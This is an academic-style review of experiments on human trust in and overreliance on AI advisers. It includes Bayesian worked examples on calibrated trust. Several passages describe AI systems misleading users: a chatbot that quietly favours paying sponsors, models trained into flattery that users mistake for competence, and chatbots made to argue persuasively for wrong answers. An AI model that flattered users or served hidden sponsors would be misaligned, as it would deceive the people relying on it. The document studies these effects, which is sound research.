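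Common measures of trust often fail to separate trust in a system's reliability from trust in its good will. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. They note that a widely used questionnaire puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on the same scale, so a high score could reflect either. Esterwood and Roesler write in *Benevolence in Human-Robot Interaction* that studies of whether a robot seems to mean well define benevolence differently and use measures that are not comparable.

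Comparing trust only with accuracy can miss cases where users misjudge an adviser's aims. *Why we believe chatbots* calls trust in a chatbot calibrated when a user's willingness to act on its outputs matches how accurate and verifiable those outputs are. Clara's trust could meet that standard even if the chatbot gave her true, easily checked facts about a sponsor's policy and left out a better policy.

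Even a record of the chatbot's recommendations may mislead Clara. Suppose it answers 100 questions about which policy to buy. In 80 cases no sponsor is involved, and it names the best policy 90% of the time. In the other 20 an insurer has paid, and it names the best policy only 40% of the time. It is therefore right in 72 + 8 = 80 cases. If Clara knows this total and expects 80% accuracy, her trust matches the average. But when a sponsor is involved, and her interests conflict with the website's, she expects twice the accuracy she should. If she can check only the answers without a sponsor, she will expect 90% and overestimate the sponsored recommendations even more.

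### Advice from an imitation of convicts

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested whether people discount moral advice from an algorithm when they have reason to doubt its morals. In March 2021 they recruited 2,017 US residents online and paid each $1.25. They analysed the answers of the 1,593 who passed a comprehension question. Their three experiments used the same procedure.

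1. The participant imagines having to choose between a friend and a stranger. She is either a recruiter filling a job, a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or a health official allotting the next place on a kidney waiting list. The recruiter, for example, thinks the stranger is better qualified but feels an obligation to her friend.
2. An adviser tells her that favouring the friend is ethically acceptable, or that it is unacceptable. The software picks one of these answers at random.
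3. She rates how far she agrees that she would favour the stranger, from 0 to 100.

Participants were also told that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. The description of the adviser varied. In the first experiment, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated the judgements of impartial people. In the second, participants were told that the basis of the algorithm's advice was unknown. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals.

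The table shows how much the average rating changed between the two kinds of advice, and what share of participants leaned towards the friend (a rating below 50).

| Adviser | Shift in rating (points) | Favoured friend when told it was acceptable | Favoured friend when told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 12.8 | 34% | 20% |
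| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 32% | 21% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 27% | 28% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 36% | 15% |

Participants effectively ignored the human convict's advice, which had a 1.6-point effect that was not statistically significant. But they responded to the algorithm that imitated convicts about as much as to an impartial person. They also did not ignore the algorithm when they were told nothing about the basis of its advice, although that advice made little difference in the kidney scenario.

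Participants were mostly unaware that the advice had influenced them, or unwilling to admit it. Only 21% to 26% said they would have judged differently without the advice, while 51% to 60% thought most other participants would have.

The key comparison, between the human convict and the algorithm that imitated convicts, is weakened by the lack of random assignment. Krügel and colleagues ran all the sessions with the algorithm first and those with the human convict afterwards. Between 60% and 67% of participants with the human convict were men, compared with 35% to 46% of those with the algorithm. After the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, the gap between the two advisers' effects shrank only from 15.9 points to 14.2. Other differences between the groups may remain, but they would have to be large to explain that gap.

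### Did participants think well of the algorithm?

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people overtrust AI, but their experiments measured only how much the advice influenced participants. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the adviser, including whether it was competent, well-meaning or likely to be right. The dilemmas also had no agreed correct answer, so we cannot say how much trust the information warranted.

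Some participants may have had a sensible reason to treat the two advisers differently, because the human adviser was one convict and the algorithm drew on the judgements of many. If each convict judged such cases correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority view of 101 convicts would be right about 98% of the time. Their mistakes may well not be independent, because convicts may share a bias that averaging doesn't remove. The instructions also did not say that the algorithm followed the majority. Still, a participant could have preferred the algorithm without thinking that a machine was kinder or more honest than a convict. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding a condition in which a person reports the majority view of 101 convicts.

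Krügel and colleagues suggest another explanation for the second experiment. Choosing between friendship and duty is unpleasant, and participants may have assumed that the algorithm was sound because they wanted its advice to settle the dilemma. That would be a bias in how they handled incomplete information, as the Yamagishis' definition requires, but it would not come from a high opinion of others in general.

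Participants may also have used the advice as an excuse to favour the friend. The third experiment allows a rough check. Participants who heard from the human convict gave average ratings of about 63 and 64, whichever advice he gave, which may be close to what people would have chosen without advice. Compared with those ratings, the algorithm's approval moved ratings about 9 points towards the friend, and its disapproval moved them about 7 points towards the stranger. An excuse would explain only the move towards the friend, so some participants seem to have taken the algorithm's disapproval seriously, though the researchers recruited the compared groups separately.

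Politeness is a less likely explanation. Reluctance to insult a partner affects people's choices in the trust game. If it also made people follow advice, they should have followed the human convict's advice more than the algorithm's, but they followed the algorithm's more.

Other studies suggest that people can follow moral advice from AI without thinking highly of the AI. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally in response to both. They also cite work in which AI persuaded people without giving good reasons, as though people accepted any advice that seemed good enough. If that also happened in Krügel and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on the algorithm too much without overestimating its good will.

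### Advisers with hidden aims

The owners of Clara's insurance chatbot had a motive she did not know about. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) studied advice from people with a hidden stake and from an algorithm trained on their advice.

Leib and colleagues first asked 367 people to write advice for strangers who would roll a die in private and report the result. The strangers' pay rose with the number they reported, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Half of the advice was meant to encourage honesty, and its writers could earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll. The other half was meant to encourage dishonesty, and its writers could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. The rules forbade the writers to mention this bonus. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on each kind of advice separately and had it write more.

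In the main experiment, 1,817 new participants each rolled a die. Some got no advice, and the rest read a text by a person or by the model. Half of those who read a text learned which of the two had written it. None of them learned that the human writers' bonuses depended on what readers did.

In the experiment, advice to cheat made people cheat more, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. This was true of both human and AI advice, whether or not participants knew which they were reading. Those who knew were told only whether a person or a machine had written the advice, not what the writer stood to gain, so the effect of revealing an adviser's motive was not tested.

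It also does not show that participants thought well of the adviser. They could work out without help that always reporting a six earns £3, compared with an average of £1.75 for reporting honestly. Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to cheat can serve as a justification and let people share the responsibility with the adviser, even if the adviser is a machine. People can use advice this way while thinking badly of the adviser. The need for a justification would also explain why only the advice to cheat worked, since people need no excuse for being honest.

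Clara is in a different position because the insurer's gain is her loss. If she follows a sponsored recommendation, she is probably not looking for an excuse, so her choice is better evidence of whether she thinks the adviser is on her side. But she might follow it only because she thinks the chatbot knows more about insurance than she does. To separate these beliefs, an experimenter could keep the chatbot's knowledge the same for everyone and tell participants what share of the chatbots favour a sponsor. If participants also knew that the chatbots that favour a sponsor were as friendly as those that don't, anyone who thought a friendly chatbot was less likely to favour a sponsor than that share implies would be overestimating its good will.

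#### Flattery

An adviser can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and if people rate agreement highly, the training can produce a system that flatters. Developers can cause this without intending to, so a user may be right about their aims and still misjudge the system.

A preprint cited by Everett and colleagues suggests that flattering AI tools worsen people's existing tendency to search for information in ways that support what they believe. It also suggests that people see these tools as more intelligent and more moral. The second finding is relevant to good will because users gave the tools moral credit for flattery, which does not serve them. The evidence is preliminary, and people might call a system moral simply because it shares their opinions.

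People can mistake flattery for intelligence, as a calculation shows. Sam is 90% sure that his business plan is good when he shows it to a chatbot. He thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be discerning or useless. A discerning adviser praises 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a useless one praises half of all plans at random. Given Sam's confidence in his plan, a discerning adviser would praise it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. So if the chatbot praises the plan, Sam should raise the probability that it is discerning from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.5), or about 62%.

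Sam has overlooked the possibility that the chatbot praises everything. If he had considered this at the start and thought all three kinds of adviser equally likely, its praise would have been evidence that it was a flatterer.

| Kind of adviser | Chance of praising Sam's plan | Probability after praise |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.83 | 36% |
| Useless | 0.50 | 21% |
| Flatterer | 1.00 | 43% |

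Sam applied Bayes' rule correctly in the first calculation, but he mistakenly considered only the chatbot's competence. If the evidence gave him reason to suspect flattery, he has overtrusted the chatbot by the evidence-relative standard, even though he never formed an opinion of its good will. If he asks about several plans and is confident in all of them, each compliment will raise his estimate of the chatbot's competence instead of correcting his mistake.

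### Do people expect too much of AI partners?

Games played for money let researchers compare what people expect of an AI partner with what it does, but they are a poor test of good will. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A program may therefore sacrifice nothing when it returns money, unlike a person. The games can still show whether people misjudge the behaviour that training or programming has produced.

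People seem to expect about as much of AI as of other people at a first meeting. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes large online studies in which most participants expected their partner to cooperate, whether it was human or AI. But they were less willing to cooperate in return with an AI, and exploited it more.

In *Effects of Algorithm Aversion and Betrayal Aversion on Trust in AI*, Takagi, Li and colleagues (2024) had 284 people play a trust game with a known chance that the partner would return the money. The partner was a person or an AI, and either made a real decision or acted at random. Participants also faced a lottery with the same structure. The lowest chance of repayment they required did not depend on whether the partner was a person or an AI, or on whether the partner made a real decision or acted at random. In every version, they were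 more willing to trust than to enter the lottery.

Takagi and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence in both people and algorithms. But participants knew the odds, so their answers show how sure they needed to be before taking a risk, not that they expected too much. Politeness doesn't easily explain the results either, since refusing to bet on a random program insults nobody. In Dunning and colleagues' earlier experiment, people trusted less when a coin decided for their partner. Perhaps people are polite to anything experimenters present as a partner, or perhaps they find the trust game more appealing than a lottery.

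People treat AI and human partners differently when they play repeatedly. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled as human and some as AI. Each partner returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, so the two types differed only in their labels. Participants invested equally often in both types at first, but came to invest more often in the AI partners. They were also less likely to stop investing in an AI than in a human after that partner failed to return the money.

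Investment in human partners fell faster when they returned money less often, but an AI partner's return rate made no significant difference to how investment changed over time. Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that participants learned less from an AI's failures than from a human's, but equally from the successes of both.

In such a model, each loss reduces a player's expectation of repayment by a fraction equal to the learning rate. Suppose a player expects repayment with a probability of 50% and then suffers three losses in a row. With a learning rate of 0.3, the expectation falls to 17%, but with a rate of 0.1, it falls only to 36%. These rates are illustrative and do not come from the study. A player may learn slowly from an AI because they see its failure as a glitch, when they would see the same failure by a person as a betrayal.

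This could matter for people who take advice from machines. The case for trusting strangers depended on leaving the bad ones quickly, and these players were slow to leave bad AI partners. But the model also suggested that players explored more with AI partners, following expected winnings less closely, so some of the extra investment may have come from experimenting rather than from a better opinion of the machine.

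#### When the bots were more generous

The clearest contrary evidence comes from an experiment in which people expected too little of AI partners. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, recruited 675 people for two studies. In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and could send a question to each of two candidates and read the replies. She could then keep her points or invest them in one candidate, who received 30 points and returned a share to her. Both candidates decided what they would return before they knew her choice. Afterwards she said what she had expected from each candidate and saw what both had decided.

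In some groups all the candidates were human, and in others half were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The bots were given the rules and a persona but no strategy. In the first study, nobody told participants that they might meet bots.

Over the nine rounds the researchers analysed, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points and the humans in the same groups returned 11.4, so a selector gained nearly 8 points on average by choosing a bot over a human. In principle, selectors could easily have told the bots from the humans, because the bots' messages were about two and a half times as long. Yet selectors who invested chose a human 53% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. They made the less profitable choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the all-human groups.

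| Candidates in the mixed groups | Points returned | Points selectors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bots, all rounds | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Humans, first round | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Humans, last round | 9.7 | 13.7 |

Selectors began with a fairly accurate view of the humans but came to think too well of them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited the bots' generosity to the humans. The researchers found no sign that selectors disliked bots as such, since selectors chose whichever candidate they expected to return more, though those expectations were mistaken.

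In the all-human groups, selectors expected 12.8 points and received 12.3, so they did not show the pessimism that Fetchenhauer and Dunning found in simpler trust games. Selectors here could question the candidates, and they learned what the candidate they rejected would have done. Such complete feedback reduced cynicism in *Why So Cynical?*, but it cannot fully explain the selectors' accuracy, because selectors' estimates of humans in the mixed groups were already close in the first round.

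Everyone in the second study was told that some candidates might be bots, and half of the groups also saw labels showing which candidates were bots. When selectors who saw the labels invested, they chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% of the time in the last five. The labels let them learn about each type separately, and by the final round they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, though they still slightly underestimated the bots. On average, selectors who saw labels missed out on 2.7 points a round compared with the best available choice, while those without labels missed out on 3.9.

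This result counts against any general claim that people think too well of machines, but the bots happened to be more generous than people. Without labels, selectors expected almost the same from both, and expecting the same from two groups that differ means underestimating the more generous one and overestimating the other. If the bots had been programmed to keep most of the points, the same selectors might well have overestimated them.

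## How far do people follow automated advice they cannot check?

The players who met bots in Jiang and colleagues' game learned after every round what each candidate had returned. People who take advice from machines often learn much less. Suppose Nadia owns a flat in Lisbon and uses a chatbot for the paperwork. It translates a letter from the tax office, but her Portuguese is too weak for her to spot a mistake. It suggests a rent for next year, and she will never learn what another rent would have brought in. It also summarises an 80-page contract, and it would take her a day to read the contract and check the summary.

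Nadia can't check the translation because she lacks the skill, and she can't check the rent because she gets no feedback. She could check the contract, but it may not be worth her while. If a day is worth £150 to her and a mistake in the summary would cost her £1,000, spending a day reading the contract is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of such a mistake is above 15%. So it can be sensible not to check, but then if her estimate of that chance is too low, nothing corrects it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts less and did worse when they had access to AI.

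Experiments usually recreate Nadia's problem with the rent by giving people advice without feedback. Judged by results, anyone who follows bad advice in them has relied on it too much. But to show evidence-relative overtrust, researchers also need to find out what people knew about the adviser and how accurate they thought it was.

### Advice about whether to trust a person

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) added an adviser to the trust game, so a player has to judge both a stranger's good will and the adviser's accuracy. They had outlined the design in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023).

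In this version, players meet a new partner each round and hand over all their money or none. The experimenters triple any money handed over, and the partner returns half or keeps everything. In one round, the player receives advice based on the new partner's earlier decisions and learns whether it comes from an expert or an AI language model.

Klingbeil and colleagues report that just knowing advice came from an AI made players rely on it too much. The players followed it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the other information they had, which often left them and other people worse off. Voorter's *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, adds that the players followed the AI more than the human expert.

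Schreck and colleagues treat following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust. Players receive advice only once, so they have no reason from experience to think it more reliable than their own judgement. They should therefore reject it, at least when it is most counterintuitive. The researchers planned to identify counterintuitive advice by asking players for their own view and by observing a control group who saw the same history without advice.

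However, acting against one's first impression can be reasonable. In the outlined game, a player gains half her stake if the partner pays and loses all of it if he doesn't, so she should hand over the stake only if she puts the chance of repayment above 67%. Suppose the partner's record makes her 80% sure that he will pay, but the AI advises her to keep her money. If she thinks the AI judges 70% of partners correctly and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to 63%. She should then follow the advice, although she still thinks the partner will probably pay. The AI must be more accurate to justify following more surprising advice. If the record makes her only 30% sure and the AI advises her to hand over the money, she should do so only if she thinks it judges more than 82% of partners correctly.

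The assumption about unrelated mistakes favors the AI. If the player has seen the same record the AI used, its advice adds no new facts, and she should follow it only if she thinks the AI reads such records better than she does. This makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because people may have reason to think a language model is good at finding patterns. We can infer from players following the advice that they gave it a lot of weight. To show that they gave it too much, we would have to compare the accuracy they expected with the accuracy they had reason to expect.

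Voorter tried a simpler version with 71 participants, nearly all of them young women studying psychology. They saw a summary of a partner's last three moves, along with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant. They then decided whether to risk their money. Each made 32 decisions, half of them under time pressure. They followed the two advisers about equally often, with or without time pressure. The sample was smaller than the planned minimum of 104, but the confidence interval makes a difference of more than about 8 percentage points unlikely.

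Voorter suggests that the results differ because Klingbeil and colleagues used experts as the human advisers. But that should have had the opposite effect, since people who prefer an AI to an expert should prefer it even more to a fellow student. A better explanation may be that the earlier players also read the AI's reasons, while the Radboud participants saw only its recommendation. If so, a well-written argument may persuade people more than the name "ChatGPT" does.

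### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice that contained no information. Participants completed a simulated drone mission with 12 trials. In each trial, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second apiece. Four images had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

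A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants' choices at random. The participants chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that its program processed images and that it could make mistakes. They didn't know that its answers were random, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
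|---|---|---|
| First choices that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Choices reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Choices reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final choices correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last row covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed, which were half of the total. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their first choice, so their accuracy across all trials fell less, to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

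Whether a participant should reverse her choice depends on how accurate she thinks the robot is compared with herself. Let *a* be the probability that her first choice is right and *b* the probability that the robot is right. If their mistakes are independent, they can disagree in two ways. She is right and the robot wrong with probability *a*(1 − *b*), and the robot is right and she is wrong with probability *b*(1 − *a*). If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, she should reverse when

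*b*(1 − *a*) > *a*(1 − *b*), which simplifies to *b* > *a*

A person should follow a robot's advice only if she thinks it is more accurate than she is. If she is right 72% of the time and switches her answer whenever a robot that answers at random disagrees, she will be right in only 28% of those cases. If the robot were right 85% of the time, she would be right in 69% of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also explains reliance on language models by how accurate people think the model is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake.

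Participants' choices were consistent with their beliefs. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 on average, and their own 2.85, on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). The more highly they rated the robot compared with themselves, the more often they deferred to it. They also deferred more when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed their choice had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Participants were more reluctant to change their answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, as they should be if killing a civilian is the worse mistake.

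The question is then whether participants' opinion of the robot was too high. It clearly was by the outcome-relative standard, since the robot's advice was no more accurate than chance. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that participants might have worked this out, because the robot said it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time.

The disagreements were weaker evidence against the robot than they seem. Suppose a participant who is right 65% of the time works with an excellent robot that is right 95% of the time. They will disagree in 36.5% of trials (0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.95), or about 4 out of 12. With a random robot, they will disagree in about 6. Exactly 6 disagreements are only 1.6 times as likely with the random robot as with the excellent one. If the participant began 80% sure that the robot was excellent and gave a 20% chance that it was random, she should still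 be 72% sure that it is excellent after 6 disagreements in 12 trials. She should expect it to be right 82% of the time and keep following it.

This defence assumes that she had good reason for her initial high opinion of the robot. The opinion isn't foolish, since a machine that had recorded eight symbols could repeat them perfectly, but the instructions gave her little to base it on. The defence also fails for anyone who clearly remembered a symbol and saw the robot contradict it, because that is strong evidence against the robot. The experiments therefore establish outcome-relative overtrust, but they don't settle whether there was evidence-relative overtrust.

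The robot's perceived good will seems to have had little influence on whether participants gave way. The robot had nothing to gain by misleading them, and making it more humanlike hardly affected the results. In the second experiment, participants gave way to a humanoid robot in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that answered in a text box in 65.1%. In the first, whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often, and concluded that participants trusted its competence. But they collected the ratings after the task, so some participants may have rated the robot highly to make sense of having followed it.

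### Guidance that did little harm

Bad advice doesn't always influence people so strongly. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance attributed to an AI or to people, and the guidance was wrong for half of the faces. Participants knew only that the guidance might be useful, and they received no feedback except in three practice trials.

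Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Whether the guidance came from an AI or from people made no significant difference. Overall, participants judged 66% of the faces correctly, close to the 67% people managed without guidance in an earlier study.

The researchers conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it only when it was useful. But people who can judge faces for themselves will agree with correct guidance more often than with incorrect guidance even if they never read it. The table compares the results with what would happen if participants ignored the guidance and got 67% of the faces right.

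| | Agreement with correct guidance | Agreement with incorrect guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance ignored (calculated) | 26.8 out of 40 | 13.2 out of 40 |
| Observed | 30.3 out of 40 | 17.3 out of 40 |
| Difference | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Good and bad guidance influenced participants by about the same amount, so there is no sign that they could tell them apart. The guidance did little harm because it changed only about 8 of 80 answers and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The harm may have been slightly greater than this suggests, since people in the earlier study averaged 71% to 73% on the faces that Pearson and colleagues chose.

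Participants also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces. They got 62% of the faces right, compared with 70% among those who said they hadn't used it.

People probably deferred less here than in the drone task because they could look at the face while reading the guidance. In the drone task the symbols had vanished, so participants could not check one they had forgotten. The guidance had a modest influence, about what one would expect if people thought unfamiliar guidance might help in doubtful cases, so these results give no reason to think they showed evidence-relative overtrust.

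### Language models that were wrong

Chatbots can argue for their answers, which gives users more information to judge those answers by but also gives a bad adviser more ways to persuade them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 difficult questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The chatbot argued for whichever answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four discussions, this was the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant.

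When participants found out after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, they learned to tell the chatbots apart. They trusted the helpful one 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the chatbots as equally persuasive in this condition.

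In the version with feedback, some participants trusted a chatbot more than its last answer deserved, but they had good evidence for trusting it. In the first experiment, 24 participants dealt with a chatbot that was right four times out of four and then argued for a false answer. It still persuaded them more than chance would predict. After four correct answers out of four, a person who initially regarded every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely should put the chance that the fifth answer is right at 5/6, or 83%.

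Participants without feedback had only the arguments to judge by, which helped them little. The chatbots were generally no more persuasive when they argued for the truth, except with participants who were already very confident in their position. Most participants also had little reason to prefer their own judgement. An earlier group had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so on a typical question the rule *b* > *a* favours following any adviser one believes to be better than chance. Participants had more reason to trust themselves when a chatbot contradicted an answer they were sure of, and the researchers deliberately included such questions.

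Participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the first conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This resembles the Yamagishis' idea of a default expectation that people use when they lack information, although here the expectation may concern accuracy more than good will. People seem to have a lower default expectation of other people. In an experiment with feedback, participants trusted chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Among the persuasive strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most closely associated with success.

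#### Confidence without accuracy

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured beliefs about accuracy more directly. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered or declined to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some could ask a language model, which got such questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" without the AI and 6% with it.

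The third experiment also recorded participants' confidence in each answer. Half of the participants won $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| AI available, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

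If one reads the confidence scores as percentages, people without the AI judged their own accuracy almost perfectly. People with the AI overestimated theirs by 66 points when no money was at stake and by 57 points when it was. Their decision to answer followed from their confidence, because at these stakes anyone who thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right should expect to gain by answering.

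These are very large errors by the outcome-relative standard, but participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone who has often had correct answers from a chatbot has evidence that it is good at questions about films. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three newer models, which were often right about most of these questions, though all three failed the hardest one. Users surely have reason to be less confident in an answer about an obscure visual detail than in an answer to an ordinary question, since fewer people write about such details online. How much less confident depends on what a user knows about how language models learn.

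Participants with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for the others, and more of their answers were correct. The model was equally good for both groups, so those with money at stake must have used it more carefully or thought harder themselves, though they were almost as confident as the others. This suggests that participants had doubts they didn't always act on. It is also some evidence of evidence-relative overtrust, because it suggests they could have judged the advice better with the information they already had.

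In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to tell truth from lies in transcripts of a game show. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality, they did worse than they could have done alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), earlier research found that people respond more to whether a language model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. People who cannot check the answers can still see whether the answers agree with each other, but a model can be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

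High reliance on AI may also be justified. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article was written by a person and how much by an AI. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A student who first says 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60% gives the advice a weight of one half. Students gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than their peers' advice, and ChatGPT's advice improved their estimates more because it was better.

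### When people follow too little

Experiments with bad advice can show only that people follow too much of it. A person who rejects every recommendation would do very well in the drone task but lose out wherever the machine's advice was better than her own judgment. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give algorithms too little weight compared with people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described it in 2015, reporting that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation.

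*Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* found that people playing rock–paper–scissors often made too little use of an algorithm's predictions, especially after it had made early mistakes. They relied on it more if its first predictions were right. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) notes that some people dislike even algorithms that clearly succeed more often than they or human experts do.

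It can be reasonable to give up on an algorithm after a mistake, depending on how much one knew about it beforehand. Suppose Victor is right 70% of the time and expects an algorithm to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if he had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. After one mistake, he should expect it to be right 8 times out of 11, or 73%. That is still better than his own record, so if he abandons it, he trusts it too little. After a second mistake in a row, he should expect it to be right 8 times out of 12, or 67%, and go back to his own judgement.

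Fu and Hanaki review research in which people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks than in objective ones. They also cite an experiment in which giving people more freedom over the final decision made them rely too much on an algorithm, even when it performed badly.

Aversion and overreliance are easier to reconcile given that users can turn against an algorithm for its mistakes only if they find out about them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, reliance started high and fell when feedback exposed mistakes. So people are likely to learn the least caution from experience where nobody can check the advice. The pattern isn't universal, however. In Tan and colleagues' repeated trust games, players saw every loss and still gave up on an AI partner more slowly than on a human one.

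### Does following advice show trust?

People can rely on a system that they don't trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's accuracy, and one called it terrible at maths, but they used it a great deal because it was easy to reach. One said it was the only option for a student stuck at two in the morning. That choice may be sound, since the alternative is no help. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

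Trust still affects how often people follow automated advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants trusted an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Participants who trusted the system more also made less use of the evidence behind its recommendations, with a correlation of −0.29. This matters when people can check advice but doing so takes effort, because those who overestimate a system are the least likely to discover their mistake.

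*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated several kinds of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people relied on it. The effect was modest, and the study could easily have missed the influence of good will because the AI had no interests of its own. But together with the results from the drone task, this finding suggests that people follow advice they cannot check mainly because they think the machine is competent, and less because they think it means them well.

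### Does general trust predict reliance on AI?

There is weak evidence that people who expect good will from strangers follow automated advice more readily, as the Yamagishis' account would predict if it extended to machines. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no link between people's propensity to trust and their reliance on AI assistance.

Pearson and colleagues came close to testing the account itself. They gave participants a 17-item questionnaire on trust in other people, which included the statements that most people are basically honest and that most people are trustworthy. Both closely match items on the Yamagishis' scale. But the 17 items didn't measure a single trait, so the researchers used only four, which ask how readily the respondent trusts others. Scores on these four items did not predict how well participants could tell real faces from artificial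 ones. But more trusting participants judged faces to be real more often, so a trusting default may have influenced their judgement of the faces themselves.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who believed their guidance came from an AI were worse at telling the faces apart if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Attitudes to AI made no such difference among participants who believed the guidance came from people. This may be because AI enthusiasts followed incorrect guidance more often, but the researchers tested whether attitudes were linked to accuracy, not to reliance.

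Studies that find no effect of general trust on reliance don't rule one out, because any effect is probably small. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England between trust in people and trust in automation. *Show me the evidence* reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in a system and following its recommendations. If general trust affected reliance only through trust in the system, and if these figures applied to the same people, the correlation between general trust and reliance would be about 0.45 × 0.425, or 0.19. General trust would then account for less than 4% of the variation in reliance. A study would need about 215 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and Pearson and colleagues had about 150 in each group.

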